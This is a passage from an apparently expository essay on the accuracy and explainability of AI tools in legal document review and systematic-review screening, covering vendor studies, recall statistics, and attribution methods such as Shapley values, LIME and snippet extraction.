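Relativity, which sells aiR Review, distributes the Redgrave study under the title *Putting Gen AI to the Test* and describes it as independent. But Relativity had earlier worked with Redgrave Data, a business that shares the law firm's name, on Relativity's *Beyond the Bar*, an evaluation of the same product. The law firm has kept its prompts confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether another lawyer could have written equally good ones in 18 hours.

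Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant whose reviewers did not know they were part of a study. Keeping reviewers unaware is a safeguard, because people may work differently when they know they are being compared with a machine. But Redgrave supervised the team, and Cimplifi promotes AI-assisted review in the same announcement.

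Cormack and Grossman invented S-CAL and the other method that does best in their reanalysis, and they already had the expert's answers when they ran both. They started from open-source software that they had used in public tests in 2015 and 2016, which left less room for tuning, although they modified it.

Keeling and his co-authors (2020) maintained that human review clearly improves on what predictive software produces. Grossman and Cormack (2021) objected that software followed by human reading is itself a form of technology-assisted review, so its success could not show that people do better without the software. Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet (2021), two of Keeling's co-authors, joined him in answering the charge of a "material error". Keeling, who had defended human reviewers, has since published a study in which they do badly. His critics still object to a comparison that mixes software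 with human reading.

The evidence supports Cormack and Grossman's criticism that the Redgrave study does not show aiR to be better than a trained classifier at finding relevant documents. Their criticism does not affect another result, which probably matters more to most litigants. One lawyer with a prompt came about as close to the expert's judgement as 24 reviewers did, in a fraction of the time. It is uncertain how far this holds elsewhere, because the study covered one case, one team and one set of prompts, on a non-random part of an archive of 1.4 million documents. The opioid litigation was also in the news for years, so the model may have learned a good deal about it in training, which would not be true of a dispute about van brakes.

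### An easier case, and what to do with "borderline"

The idea of giving a model the instructions that lawyers write for human reviewers goes back at least to *Beyond the Bar* (Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes its test of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as the first in a live legal matter. It reports 96% recall and 60% precision for a system that was not tuned to the case. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

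Redgrave lawyers later tested aiR on 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments, from a closed case in which a client had answered a regulator's subpoena. A draft of *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reported recall of 89%. The published version, in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*'s *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), reports recall of 83.9% and precision of 84.7%. The team understood that the tool was running the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this result is dated too.

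The lawyers first tried their prompt on two sets of 50 documents and revised it after each, because the model was relying too heavily on certain industry terms. Two lawyers who had led the original review then divided the 1,600 documents between them and decided which were responsive. They had instructions not to defer to the model's predictions or the earlier labels, a weaker safeguard than the blind reading in the opioid study. The results by label were:

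| aiR's label | Documents | Responsive | Share responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 | 85% |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 | 19% |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 | 2% |
| Junk | 62 | 2 | 3% |
| Error | 16 | 9 | 56% |

The published recall of 84% counts only the top row as found, or 469 of the 559 responsive documents. If the borderline documents count too, recall rises to 96.2% and precision falls to 58.4%. The opioid study's 88% recall includes borderline documents, so the comparable figure here is 96%. The tool therefore did worse in the opioid case, perhaps because the legal test was harder. More than half of the documents in the error row, which aiR failed to process, were responsive, so a company that discards these failures may lose evidence.

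With borderline documents counted as relevant, precision was 58% in the subpoena case and 29% in the opioid case. Keeling attributes the low precision in the opioid study partly to low richness, since only 7.3% of the sample was responsive. A calculation from the subpoena results is consistent with this. In that sample, 35% of the documents were responsive, and aiR wrongly marked 37% of the others as relevant or borderline. With the same error rates and the opioid sample's richness, precision would have been about 17%, so the opioid study's 29% is rather good by comparison.

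Cormack and Grossman reply that they know of no evidence for the claim about richness, and that methods in the 2009 TREC tests reached 67% to 88% precision at richness of 0.3% to 1.5%. Those results show that a method can be precise at low richness if it raises very few false alarms, but they don't contradict the arithmetic for a method that raises many. Cormack and Grossman also expect relevant documents to be rarer in the full archive of 1.4 million documents, and point out that the tools would do worse there if Keeling is right.

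The subpoena study is most useful for showing where the tool goes wrong. The lawyers also had it sort the documents by issue, and one issue covered only 2023. aiR could not use the dates stored with the documents. It found all 17 documents on that issue, along with 76 that did not belong, many from other years. It missed a good deal on an issue whose evidence was mostly in spreadsheets and charts. The lawyers gave up on the client's working papers altogether, partly because ticked boxes do not appear in extracted text. Anyone who knows what text the model receives can predict these mistakes without asking the model for a reason.

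### Choosing studies for medical reviews

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they write a systematic review, which tries to collect all the studies on a question. They screen hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts against written criteria, then read the full text of those that pass. They usually describe errors by sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (the share of irrelevant studies they correctly exclude).

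A result reported without these two figures can be almost uninformative. In *Large language models streamline automated systematic review* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), three models screened 811 records from an earlier review of anaesthesia for hip fracture surgery. GPT-4 made the same decision as the original reviewers on 92% of the abstracts, a Mistral model on 84% and Claude 3 on 69%. But only 29 of the records had passed the original screening, so a program that rejected everything would have been right 96% of the time while finding none of those 29.

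Elicit, which sells a screening tool, reports 93.6% sensitivity and 62.8% specificity in its own evaluation. At those rates, the tool would keep 27 of the 29 relevant studies in the hip fracture records and 291 of the 782 irrelevant ones. The researchers would read 318 records instead of 811 but miss two relevant studies. Whether that is acceptable depends on which two they miss. *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis*, from Covidence, another vendor, warns that an average can hide poor performance on the studies most likely to influence a review's conclusions.

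Some tools apply the criteria one at a time and record a failed criterion as the reason for excluding a paper. This can make errors easier to find and correct in bulk. A researcher who sees forty papers excluded for "follow-up under one year" may realise that the review didn't need that criterion, and can restore all forty by changing it. Elicit traced half of its wrong exclusions to badly generated criteria and estimates that sensitivity would be about 96.4% with good ones.

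The recorded reason may still be incomplete. Paperguide's *Getting Started* tells users to order their criteria deliberately, because the first one a paper fails becomes its exclusion reason. Suppose a study is not randomised and its patients had knee surgery, which the review does not cover. The recorded reason is "not randomised" if the criterion on study design comes first, and "wrong operation" if the order is reversed. Even if an author proves that the trial was randomised after all, the paper will still be excluded because of the operation.

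### When experts disagree

Covidence compares models with two people who screen independently and then settle their differences. The opioid study relied on one expert, and in the subpoena study only one of the two lawyers decided each document. A second opinion could have changed the results a great deal. In earlier research collected by Cormack and Grossman, the overlap between different professionals who judged the same documents ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. When a state archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap between his two sets of judgments was 0.602 to 0.806, depending on the category.

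These overlaps are easier to interpret as recall. If two reviewers each mark n documents relevant and agree on s of them, the overlap is s/(2n − s), and the recall of either one measured against the other is s/n. Therefore

recall = 2 × overlap ÷ (1 + overlap)

At an overlap of 0.350, recall is 52%, and at 0.158 it is 27%. The archivist's recall, measured against his own other reading, would be 75% to 89%. A tool as good as a competent professional could therefore score 52%, and aiR's 88% is near the top of what one person achieves against himself. However, the formula assumes that both reviewers mark the same number of documents. aiR marked three times as many as the expert, which tends to raise recall regardless of how good the judgements are.

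Some disagreements are slips, which a reviewer would correct on a second look. Others come from reading the request differently, and it is doubtful whether these are errors. Suppose the van maker's expert finds 500 relevant documents in the company's files. The drivers' expert also counts suspicions, such as Ruth's about the pads, and finds 600. If the review found 400 of the 500 and 20 of the extra 100, the same review has a recall of 80% according to the van maker's expert and 70% according to the drivers' expert. A larger sample would make each estimate more precise, but the parties or the judge would still have to decide whether a suspicion counts as a defect.

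Comparisons between methods are more robust than the error rates. Cormack and Grossman accept that an independent expert need not be infallible to support a comparison of two methods on the same task, and an expert with unusual views will often lower both methods' scores. But the comparison may be unfair if one method had better access to those views. If the lawyer who wrote Redgrave's prompts understood the drug rules as the expert did, and the contract lawyers understood them a little differently, some of aiR's lead came from the briefing. A clearer briefing might then have helped the human team just as much. Having a second expert judge the same 1,000 documents would be a cheap test of this.

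### The rate and the email

Suppose the van maker's tool has a recall of 88% and marks Ruth's email not relevant. Recall covers only the documents that really are relevant, and whether her email is one of them is in dispute, so 88% is not the chance that this decision is right. Elusion, the share of documents marked not relevant that are in fact relevant, is closer to what the drivers want to know.

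The tool's label is even more informative. In the subpoena study, 19% of the documents marked borderline were responsive, compared with only 2% of those marked not relevant, so a lawyer with a few spare hours should read the borderline documents. But these figures are averages over all documents with the same label. Ruth's email is a short message about an order, with a worry about stopping distances in the middle. Among emails of that kind marked not relevant, far more than 2% could be relevant.

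Two reviews with identical recall can also miss very different documents. If there are 500 relevant documents, a review with 88% recall misses 60 of them. In one review, those 60 might be a random assortment of badly scanned invoices, long reports and emails with the wrong attachment. In another, they might all be short messages from engineers who avoided naming the problem. The drivers would have much more reason to complain about the second review, but they couldn't tell the two apart from the recall figure.

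Someone has to examine the misses to find what they have in common. Keeling and colleagues could do this for the issue limited to 2023 because they knew the model had not received the dates. If the model had received all of Ruth's email and rejected it for being short, they would have needed evidence of which features of the text affected the decision.

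## How attributions, extracted passages and written rationales are produced

Suppose an engineer at the van maker wants to know why the tool rejected Ruth's email. An attribution would give each word a score for how far it moved the decision. An extracted passage would be a piece of the email offered as the reason for the decision, and a written rationale would be a reason stated in the model's own words. Some methods of producing these only require running the model again on altered text, while others require its internal numbers, which a company that rents a model usually can't get.

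### Reading weights and deleting words

With a linear classifier, the attribution can be calculated directly from the model's weights. In *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019) multiply each word's weight by its value in the document, which can be a count or just 1 if the word is present. This takes one multiplication per word. In the earlier calculation for Ruth's email, "pads" contributes most, and the contributions and the starting value add up to the total.

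To find the smallest set of words that accounts for the decision, they also remove the largest contributors until the label flips. With a probability cut-off of 50%, removing "pads" is enough, because the probability falls from 65% to 21%. Removing only "wet" would also flip the label, by lowering the probability to 45%, so more than one set can account for the decision.

A prompted classifier has billions of weights but no single weight for the word "pads". To measure the word's effect, the engineer can delete it, run the model again and record how much the score changes. Doing this for each of the 44 words in Ruth's email takes 45 runs, including one on the full text.

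Deleting words one at a time gives misleading attributions when one word's effect on the score depends on another. Suppose a file label reads "Brake defect", and the relevance score is 0.1 with neither word, 0.3 with only "brake", 0.4 with only "defect" and 0.9 with both. Deleting "brake" lowers the score by 0.5 and deleting "defect" lowers it by 0.6. These drops add up to 1.1, but the two words together raised the score by only 0.8. A worse error, in the opposite direction, occurs when either word alone is enough for 0.9. Deleting one at a time then changes nothing, so both words appear irrelevant.

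### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a payoff among the members of a team, avoid both errors by adding the words in every possible order and averaging each word's gains. Adding "brake" first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2, and adding it after "defect" raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9, a gain of 0.5. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.35. For "defect" the gains are 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.45. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9.

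For a document with n words, the value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v is the model's score when it sees only those words. The factor in the first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only way to give each word one additive score if the scores must add up, absent words must get nothing, and a word's score must not fall when the model comes to rely on it more.

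One number per word cannot show that the score depends on the two words appearing together. A model in which "brake" always adds 0.35 and "defect" always adds 0.45, whatever else the label says, would produce the same values. A lawyer who read the values that way would expect removing "defect" to lower the score to 0.45, but it actually lowers it to 0.3.

### LIME, gradients and attention

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, looks for a simple model that behaves like the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single document. It works as follows:

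1. Make many copies of the document, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores, using no more than a fixed number of words, say ten.
5. Report the weights of that linear model as the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues used attributions to examine a classifier that sorted internet posts into Christian and atheist groups with 94% accuracy. The top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. A relevance classifier could learn to rely on an email footer in the same way, and an attribution is a good way to detect this.

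The fit can be poor if the model doesn't behave linearly even near the document, but the software can measure and report how good the fit is. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's weighting of the copies is chosen by judgement, and that a particular weighting makes the fit return Shapley values. Many programs now estimate Shapley values this way.

Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs but need access to the model's internals. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this rate for every word. For a linear classifier, the rate is the word's weight. In a deeper network it can mislead, because a score that has levelled off near its maximum barely responds to small changes, even in the words that raised it.

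DeepLIFT, one of the methods that Lundberg and Lee compare, compares the document with a neutral reference text. It passes the difference between their scores back through the network's layers and divides it among the words, so that the words' shares add up to the whole difference. Layer-wise relevance propagation is the same calculation with every reference value inside the network set to zero. The user chooses the reference text, and a different choice can change the words' scores.

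A language model computes attention weights as it runs, and they set how much it draws on each position in the text when it updates another position. Software can display these weights as an attribution by shading the words, but researchers dispute what a high weight means. By the later layers, the position of "pads" also holds information from the words around it, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to the word. A high weight also doesn't show that what the model drew from a position affected the answer, and very different weights can sometimes lead to the same output. Defenders reply that the weights the model did use were still part of the calculation. That is true, but the engineer can't tell from them what would have happened without the word, which the deletion methods at least try to measure.

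### What it costs to run the model again

In *Learning from Litigation*, Lahiri and Weninger (2024) put the cost of classifying a document with a language model at about $0.002, and the cost of human review at $0.50 to $1.00. Model prices have changed since, and reasoning models cost more per run, but the table shows the rough proportions. It assumes that every run costs the full $0.002.

| Attribution for one document | Model runs | Cost |
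|---|---|---|
| Deleting each of Ruth's 44 words in turn | 45 | $0.09 |
| Shapley values for her four sentences, exact | 16 | $0.03 |
| Shapley values for her 44 words, exact | about 18 trillion | $35 billion |
| Shapley values, estimated from a sample | 200 to 440 | $0.40 to $0.88 |
| LIME with 5,000 copies | 5,000 | $10 |

The figures for sampled attributions come from other tasks. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used 200 runs per question to estimate the effects of 100 adjectives in a prompt, and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used about 440 runs per case to explain predictions from 21 facts about a loan. The 5,000 copies come from an example by Ribeiro and colleagues, whose classifier processed them on a laptop in under three seconds. At these prices, a sampled attribution costs about as much as paying a lawyer to read the document, which is affordable for a few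 disputed emails but not for every decision.

Random variation in the model's scores is also a problem, because Shapley values add up only if the model gives the same score every time it sees the same words (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025, *llmSHAP*). Saving each answer and reusing it makes the values add up again, but it also makes the model look steadier than it is. Averaging several runs makes the values more stable, but it takes several times as much computation and still doesn't guarantee that they add up.

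A tool like aiR Review gives whole-number scores that can shift by a level between identical runs. If the score falls from 3 to 2 when the engineer deletes "pads", the deletion may have caused the drop, or the score may have changed by chance. Scoring the document a few times with and without the word would help to distinguish the two.

Deleting words also produces text that nobody would write. A model's score for "Tom K4 taking long stop wet order pads" may reveal little about how it scored the original email. Deleting whole sentences is often better, since it leaves readable text and requires fewer runs. No selection of words or sentences can express a property of the whole document. If the model gives short messages lower scores, deleting any word makes the email shorter, so the effect is spread over all 44 words and none stands out. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that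 labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that no selection of image patches can explain.

### Finding a passage and checking a quotation

A lawyer would usually prefer a passage to 44 scores. Mahoney and colleagues cut each document into overlapping snippets of 50, 100 or 200 words, run the document classifier on each snippet as if it were a whole document, and use the highest-scoring snippet as the explanation. In their collection, from a closed legal matter, an average document yielded 39 snippets of 50 words or 10 of 200. Scoring them takes little compute with logistic regression, but a prompted classifier at $0.002 a run would add about 8 cents per document for the 50-word snippets.

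An alternative is to remove the snippet and see how far the score of the remaining text falls:

(score of the document − score without the snippet) ÷ score of the document

A snippet's contribution can be measured by scoring it on its own or by calculating how much the document's score falls without it. The second value is set to zero if the score rises. Both calculations can help explain a classifier's decisions and find relevant documents it missed. In the public emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, a classifier looking for discussion of manatee protection gave one thread a score of 34.82 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50. One snippet, which objected to speedboat races in manatee habitat, scored 86.95 on its own, while the rest of the thread scored 2.92. The conversation had moved on to administrative matters, which lowered the thread's overall score.

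Scoring snippets separately assumes that at least one of them is relevant by itself. Ruth's email doesn't fit this assumption well. The whole email fits in one 50-word snippet, so the method would return all of it. If the engineer splits it into sentences instead, the linear classifier gives the one about stopping in the wet a probability of 35% and the one about the pads 48%. Neither passes, although the two together reach 79%. Removing a sentence from the full email works better here, because the probability falls from 65% to 31% without the first and to 21% without the second. Measuring how often the chosen snippets match the passages lawyers mark requires documents that lawyers have marked.

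A language model can simply copy out the text it offers as support, in the same run as the decision. The risk is that it copies inaccurately or makes something up, but a program can check for this without understanding a word:

1. Convert the quotation and the document to the same form, with the same spacing, quotation marks and hyphens.
2. Search for the quotation in the document's text, and only there, so that a sentence from the instructions doesn't pass.
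3. If it is there, record its position and show it highlighted in place.
4. If it isn't, reject the output, run the model again or send the document to a person.

Besides the citation check described earlier, aiR Review treats a missing citation as an error when it has marked a document borderline or relevant. Relativity warns that the citation check is especially likely to raise false alarms on spreadsheets and PDF forms because of their layout.

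The check establishes that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they mean what the reader will think. A model can copy "a brake defect" from "there is no sign of a brake defect" and pass. Showing the whole sentence around the quotation prevents the most obvious misreadings.

The check doesn't make the decision depend on the passage either. A different design can do that by having one model select a passage and a second decide relevance from the passage alone. Mahoney and colleagues describe a neural network like this from 2016, in which one part proposes fragments and the other classifies them. The second model can't have relied on Ruth's lunch plans if it never saw them. But this design doesn't explain why the first model picked that passage, and a passage that leaves out something important will now produce a wrong decision as well as a poor explanation.

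### Three ways to get a written rationale

A language model writes its output one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the tokens before it. So whichever the model writes first, the decision or the reason, can influence the other.

The prompt in Relativity's 2024 prototype told the model to pick out citations, then argue for and against responsiveness, and only then give a score. Traylor and Weldon (2024) explain that each step is meant to build on the one before, and conclude that the system is no longer a black box. Their explanation is a reasonable description of the design, but it doesn't support their conclusion. The model still has access to the whole email when it generates the score, so the score may depend little on the written argument.

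If a model gives its decision before its reason, the decision cannot depend on that reason, which the model writes afterwards to justify it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the model has no access to the process that produced the label and composes the explanation as it would any other text. Models that reason at length before they reply complicate this, since the visible decision may depend on earlier text that the user never sees.

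In a checklist, the model answers one criterion at a time and a fixed rule combines the answers. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi (2025) has the model grade a passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria, each in a separate run: how exactly it answers the query, whether it is on the same topic, how much of it is on the topic and whether it gives useful context. The grades are then added. A total of 10 to 12 gives a label of 3, 7 to 9 gives 2, 5 or 6 gives 1, and anything lower gives 0. Farzi also tests a version in which another run of the model sees the query, the passage and the grades, and chooses the label. That label may not match the grades, so only the fixed sum guarantees that the grades determine the result.

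For the drivers' request, the three designs might produce the following:

| Design | Output for Ruth's email | What the decision has to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Reason first | "An engineer reports long stopping distances and wants the pads tested, which suggests a brake problem. Relevant." | Nothing in particular: the model can use the reason, the email and the instructions in any proportion |
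| Decision first | "Relevant. An engineer reports long stopping distances and wants the pads tested." | Not the reason, which comes too late |
| Checklist | "K4 van: yes. Dated 2024 or 2025: yes. Brakes: yes. Reports a defect: no." The rule requires four yeses, so: not relevant. | The four answers, and nothing else |

The checklist gets the email wrong, but its output would show the drivers that the result depended entirely on the word "defect", and they could argue that the request covers a suspected defect. A program could also answer the question about the date from the file's records, without the model. The checklist doesn't explain why the model answered "no" to the last question. The rule is transparent, but each answer it uses is a small relevance decision that itself needs explaining.

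The rule for combining criteria has to fit the request. Under Farzi's sum, a document with grades of 3, 3, 3 and 0 totals 9 and gets the second-highest label, even though it fails the fourth criterion completely. This may suit a web search, but not a lawyer's request in which all four elements are necessary. Requiring a "yes" for every element, however, rejects some relevant documents. If the model recognises each of three elements in 95% of the documents that have it, and the errors are independent, only about 86% of the relevant documents pass.

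*Best in Tau@LLMJudge* (2024), an earlier version of this approach, had the highest rank correlation in a competition for automated relevance judges. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of search engines by quality under the automated labels matches their order under human labels. The result is evidence that the approach is workable, but it doesn't show what recall a legal review would have.

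Producing a rationale in the same run as the decision adds only the cost of the extra text. A four-part checklist with each part run separately costs about four times as much as a single judgement, or under a cent at the price above. Both are far cheaper than sampled attributions, which probably explains why review products offer rationales. But asking for a reason can change the decision, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, so a company that measures recall without rationales and then turns them on for the full collection has tested a different procedure from the one it uses. Only experiments on the model can show whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

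### When a different model writes the reasons

Lahiri and Weninger's system, DISCOG, uses one model to predict relevance and a separate one to explain the prediction. They tested it on 455,449 Enron emails and three document requests from the 2011 TREC Legal Track. DISCOG represents emails, requests, people and keywords as points in a graph, with lines connecting each email to its sender, recipients and keywords. A model trained on labelled emails predicts whether a line should connect an email to a request, and DISCOG ranks the collection by that prediction. GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, then receives the predictions for the top-ranked emails and must state whether each is correct and why.

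Running the language model on only the 20,000 top-ranked emails costs about $40, compared with some $900 for the whole collection. The model then gives no reasons for the other 435,000, though an opponent would most want those explained.

The reasons also can't explain the ranking, because a different model produced it. Lahiri and Weninger describe giving the language model keywords from the email, but not the connections in the graph. If an email ranked highly because its sender often wrote about online trading, the reason would have to be about something else. It is better to treat the output as a second opinion. In one example, an email reminded a colleague that company policy bans staff from trading in the commodities the company trades. The graph model marked it as relevant, but the language model judged it not relevant because it "only discusses the company policy" and not whether trading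 is legal or permitted. Lahiri and Weninger count this as a corrected mistake, which is at least debatable, since the request covered trading prohibited under any rule, standard or "other proscription".

### A classifier with rules that people can read

Another approach is to use a model that is readable from the start, so its reasons don't have to be reconstructed. In 2022 researchers proposed using Fuzzy ARTMAP, a neural network design from the early 1990s, as a trained classifier for legal review. Each document becomes a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as scores for how prominent each word is, and the network groups similar documents into categories. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (2019) describes the design as two modules, one for the inputs and one for the labels, joined by a map that links each learned category to a label.

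With two words, a category is a rectangle on a chart, covering a range of values for each word. A new training document either enlarges a rectangle that has the right label or, if that would make the rectangle too big, starts a new one. Each rectangle can be written as a rule. *An Ensemble Semi-Supervised Adaptive Resonance Theory Model with Explanation Capability* (2023) does this for a related network by rounding every value to one of, say, five levels from "very small" to "very large". For the van maker, one rule might be that if "pads" is large, "wet" is medium and "invoice" is very small, the document is relevant, with a confidence of 0.8.

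The 2022 researchers reported recall comparable to, and in some circumstances better than, that of Grossman and Cormack's continuous learning procedure on two public collections of news stories and internet posts. A readable model therefore does not necessarily find fewer documents, although neither collection resembles a company's email.

It is less clear how readable the rules are in practice. Real documents contain thousands of different words, and a rule has a condition for each of them. Because of rounding, the printed rule also only approximates the one the network applies, which matters for documents near an edge. The researchers also tried word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. With these, a rule might require the 47th number to be large, which the drivers' lawyers could not argue over as they could a rule about "pads".

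### Other documents and missing words

Suppose Tom answered Ruth with "Fine, the March order's on hold." Read alone, his reply is about purchasing, but read with Ruth's email, it is evidence that the company acted on her worry. aiR Review sends each document to the model separately, so the model can't give a reason based on an email it hasn't seen. Relativity's prototype assumed that a document's own content is enough to decide whether it is responsive, and left anything else to a separate process. One of DISCOG's examples has the same problem. An email with the subject "online trading" asks for "the scoop on France" after a conversation with someone called Mark. Lahiri and Weninger's language model labels it irrelevant because it mentions no online service, but whether it concerns one depends on what Mark said.

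If the input included the whole thread, the model could write that Tom is replying to a request to delay an order until the pads had been tested. An attribution could credit words in Ruth's message, and a quotation could come from it, as long as the software tracks which email the words are in. Somebody has to add any context that isn't in the files, such as a phone call, to the instructions.

Relevance that comes from an omission is harder to show. Imagine that the weekly report for February 2025 covers every van except the K4. Because Ruth wanted to keep the problem out of the report, the gap is probably the most interesting thing about it, but there is no word to highlight or sentence to quote. Methods like LIME and Shapley values assign no attribution to a missing word, and Lundberg and Lee make this one of their formal requirements. A linear classifier offers a partial way around this,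 because it has a fixed list of words and an attribution can compare each word's value with its average. If "brake" had a weight of 2.0 and appeared in 10% of the documents, its absence from Ruth's email would contribute −0.2. This works only for words already on the list, and a low count for "K4" would not distinguish a suspicious gap from a report on an unrelated subject.

Most decisions to discard a document are also based on something missing from it. Relativity notes that aiR occasionally quotes a document it has rejected. In its example, a search for changes of venue turns up an email ending "Hang on, gotta run, more later". Such a quotation shows the reader what the model considered and dismissed, but it can't prove that the rest of the email contains nothing relevant.

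Written rationales and checklists can state an absence directly, as in "the report does not mention the K4". A checklist will do so only if someone thought to include the question. A free rationale can state any absence, and it can just as easily say that Ruth's email contains no report of a defect. The program that checks quotations can't check that claim, because it has no quotation to search for.

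## Comparisons with passages that people marked

A lawyer who decides that an email is responsive can usually point to the words that made it so. To test a program that extracts passages, researchers have people mark the text that makes each document relevant, then measure how much the program's selections overlap with the marked text. This shows whether the program directs readers to the right place, which recall for whole documents can't show.

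### Measuring the overlap

Precision and recall work for text much as they do for documents. Precision is the share of the highlighted characters that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the marked characters that the program highlighted. Ruth's email has 212 characters, not counting the spaces between sentences. Suppose a lawyer marks the sentence about stopping in the wet (81 characters) and the one about the pads (60), 141 in total. The last column gives F1, a common measure that combines the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

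| The program highlights | Characters | Also marked by the lawyer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence about stopping | 81 | 81 | 100% | 57% | 73% |
| The sentences about the pads and the weekly report | 112 | 60 | 54% | 43% | 47% |
| "Lunch Thursday?" | 15 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The whole email | 212 | 141 | 67% | 100% | 80% |

Highlighting the whole document always gives perfect recall, because the marked text is always somewhere in it. Precision is then the share of the document that the person marked. In a short email that share is large, so the program that highlights everything gets the best F1 in the table without explaining anything. If the same 141 marked characters were in a thread of 10,000 characters, its precision would be 1.4%.

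Counting only exact matches would be too harsh. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who marks two stretches of 45 characters with 10 characters between them. A program that highlights all 100 characters has no exact match, although 90% of what it highlighted is right. But measuring overlap ignores whether the result is readable. A program that picked every other word from the lawyer's two sentences would have 100% precision and roughly 50% recall.

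### Passages from a real legal matter

Most legal reviews leave no marked passages to test explanations against. *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) used data from a closed matter in which lawyers had reviewed 688,294 documents and marked a passage in each of the 41,739 responsive ones as the justification. The passages averaged 52 words.

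The researchers kept the 23,791 documents whose passage was neither very short nor very long and appeared word for word in the text. This excluded 43% of the responsive documents, including some where the lawyer had written a comment instead of marking text. Documents whose relevance is hard to locate in a specific passage are probably over-represented among the excluded ones.

They picked the highest-scoring snippets from each remaining document, using either a classifier trained on whole documents or one trained on the lawyers' marked passages. A snippet counted as a hit if it shared any text with the marked passage. Mahoney and colleagues later repeated the test on the same data, using only the whole-document classifier. They required the shared text to be more than half of the snippet or the marked passage, whichever was shorter.

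| Snippet length | Snippets shown | Trained on marked passages, any overlap | Trained on whole documents, any overlap | Trained on whole documents, more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| 50 words | 5 | 79% | 75% | 69% |
| 100 words | 1 | 47% | 51% | 43% |
| 100 words | 5 | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| 200 words | 1 | 45% | 60% | 54% |
| 200 words | 5 | 88% | 89% | 88% |

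Picking a 50-word snippet at random would score a hit about 10% of the time under the lenient rule, because an average responsive document had 970 words and 39 overlapping snippets, and a 52-word passage touches about four of them. With 200-word snippets, the rate would be about 25%. The classifiers did much better than these rates, but longer snippets score better partly because they are more likely to overlap the passage by chance.

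Training on marked passages improved results slightly for 50-word snippets and worsened them for 200-word ones. Chhatwal and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained only on relevant text performs poorly on snippets that contain a lot of other text. Practitioners could therefore do without the marks in training.

Mahoney and colleagues conclude that for at least a third of the documents, reviewers would need to read only the 50-word snippet. But the reviewers don't know which documents these are. If a snippet looks irrelevant, either the document is irrelevant or the program picked the wrong part of it, and the reviewer has to read on to find out. Some of the snippets counted as wrong may also be good ones from equally relevant paragraphs, because the lawyers marked one justification for each document, not every relevant sentence.

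More surprisingly, the classifier in the same paper picked the lawyer's passage slightly more often in responsive documents that it wrongly rejected than in those it found. When the researchers set its cut-off to find 75% of the responsive documents, its top 50-word snippet matched the lawyer's passage in 33.5% of the documents it found. The figure for all responsive documents was 35.0%, which implies about 40% for the rejected ones. The rejected documents may just have been shorter, with fewer snippets to choose from, but a matching passage was still no sign that the decision was correct.

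Scoring each snippet on its own had a success rate of 33.5%, and measuring how much the score drops when the snippet is removed had almost the same rate, 33.2%. But the documents on which the two methods succeeded overlapped by only 59%, so for many documents they gave different explanations of the same classifier decision.

### Doing without the marks

Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, consider marking passages impractical in most reviews because it takes lawyers too long. They therefore worked on three legal matters in which nobody had marked passages. They trained a classifier on whole documents and used it to score every snippet in the responsive training documents. They then trained a second classifier to choose the explanations, using the highest-scoring snippets as examples of responsive text and random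 snippets from the non-responsive documents as counterexamples.

Without marked passages, they couldn't calculate recall either. Instead, they removed the chosen snippets and measured how much the original classifier's score for the document dropped. With the new classifier, the average drop increased from 0.47 to 0.70 in one matter and from 0.34 to 0.52 in another. It stayed at 0.31 in the third matter, where the original classifier was least accurate and so supplied the worst training snippets.

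Some of the improvement came from removing more text, as the paper acknowledges. In the matter with the largest gain, the new classifier selected 190 words per document, compared with 94 before. A more basic problem is that the measure no longer involves people. A large fall shows that the snippet mattered to the classifier, but a lawyer might not have chosen it. If the classifier relied on an email footer, removing it would count as an excellent result.

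### Three small models and 10,329 Wikipedia articles

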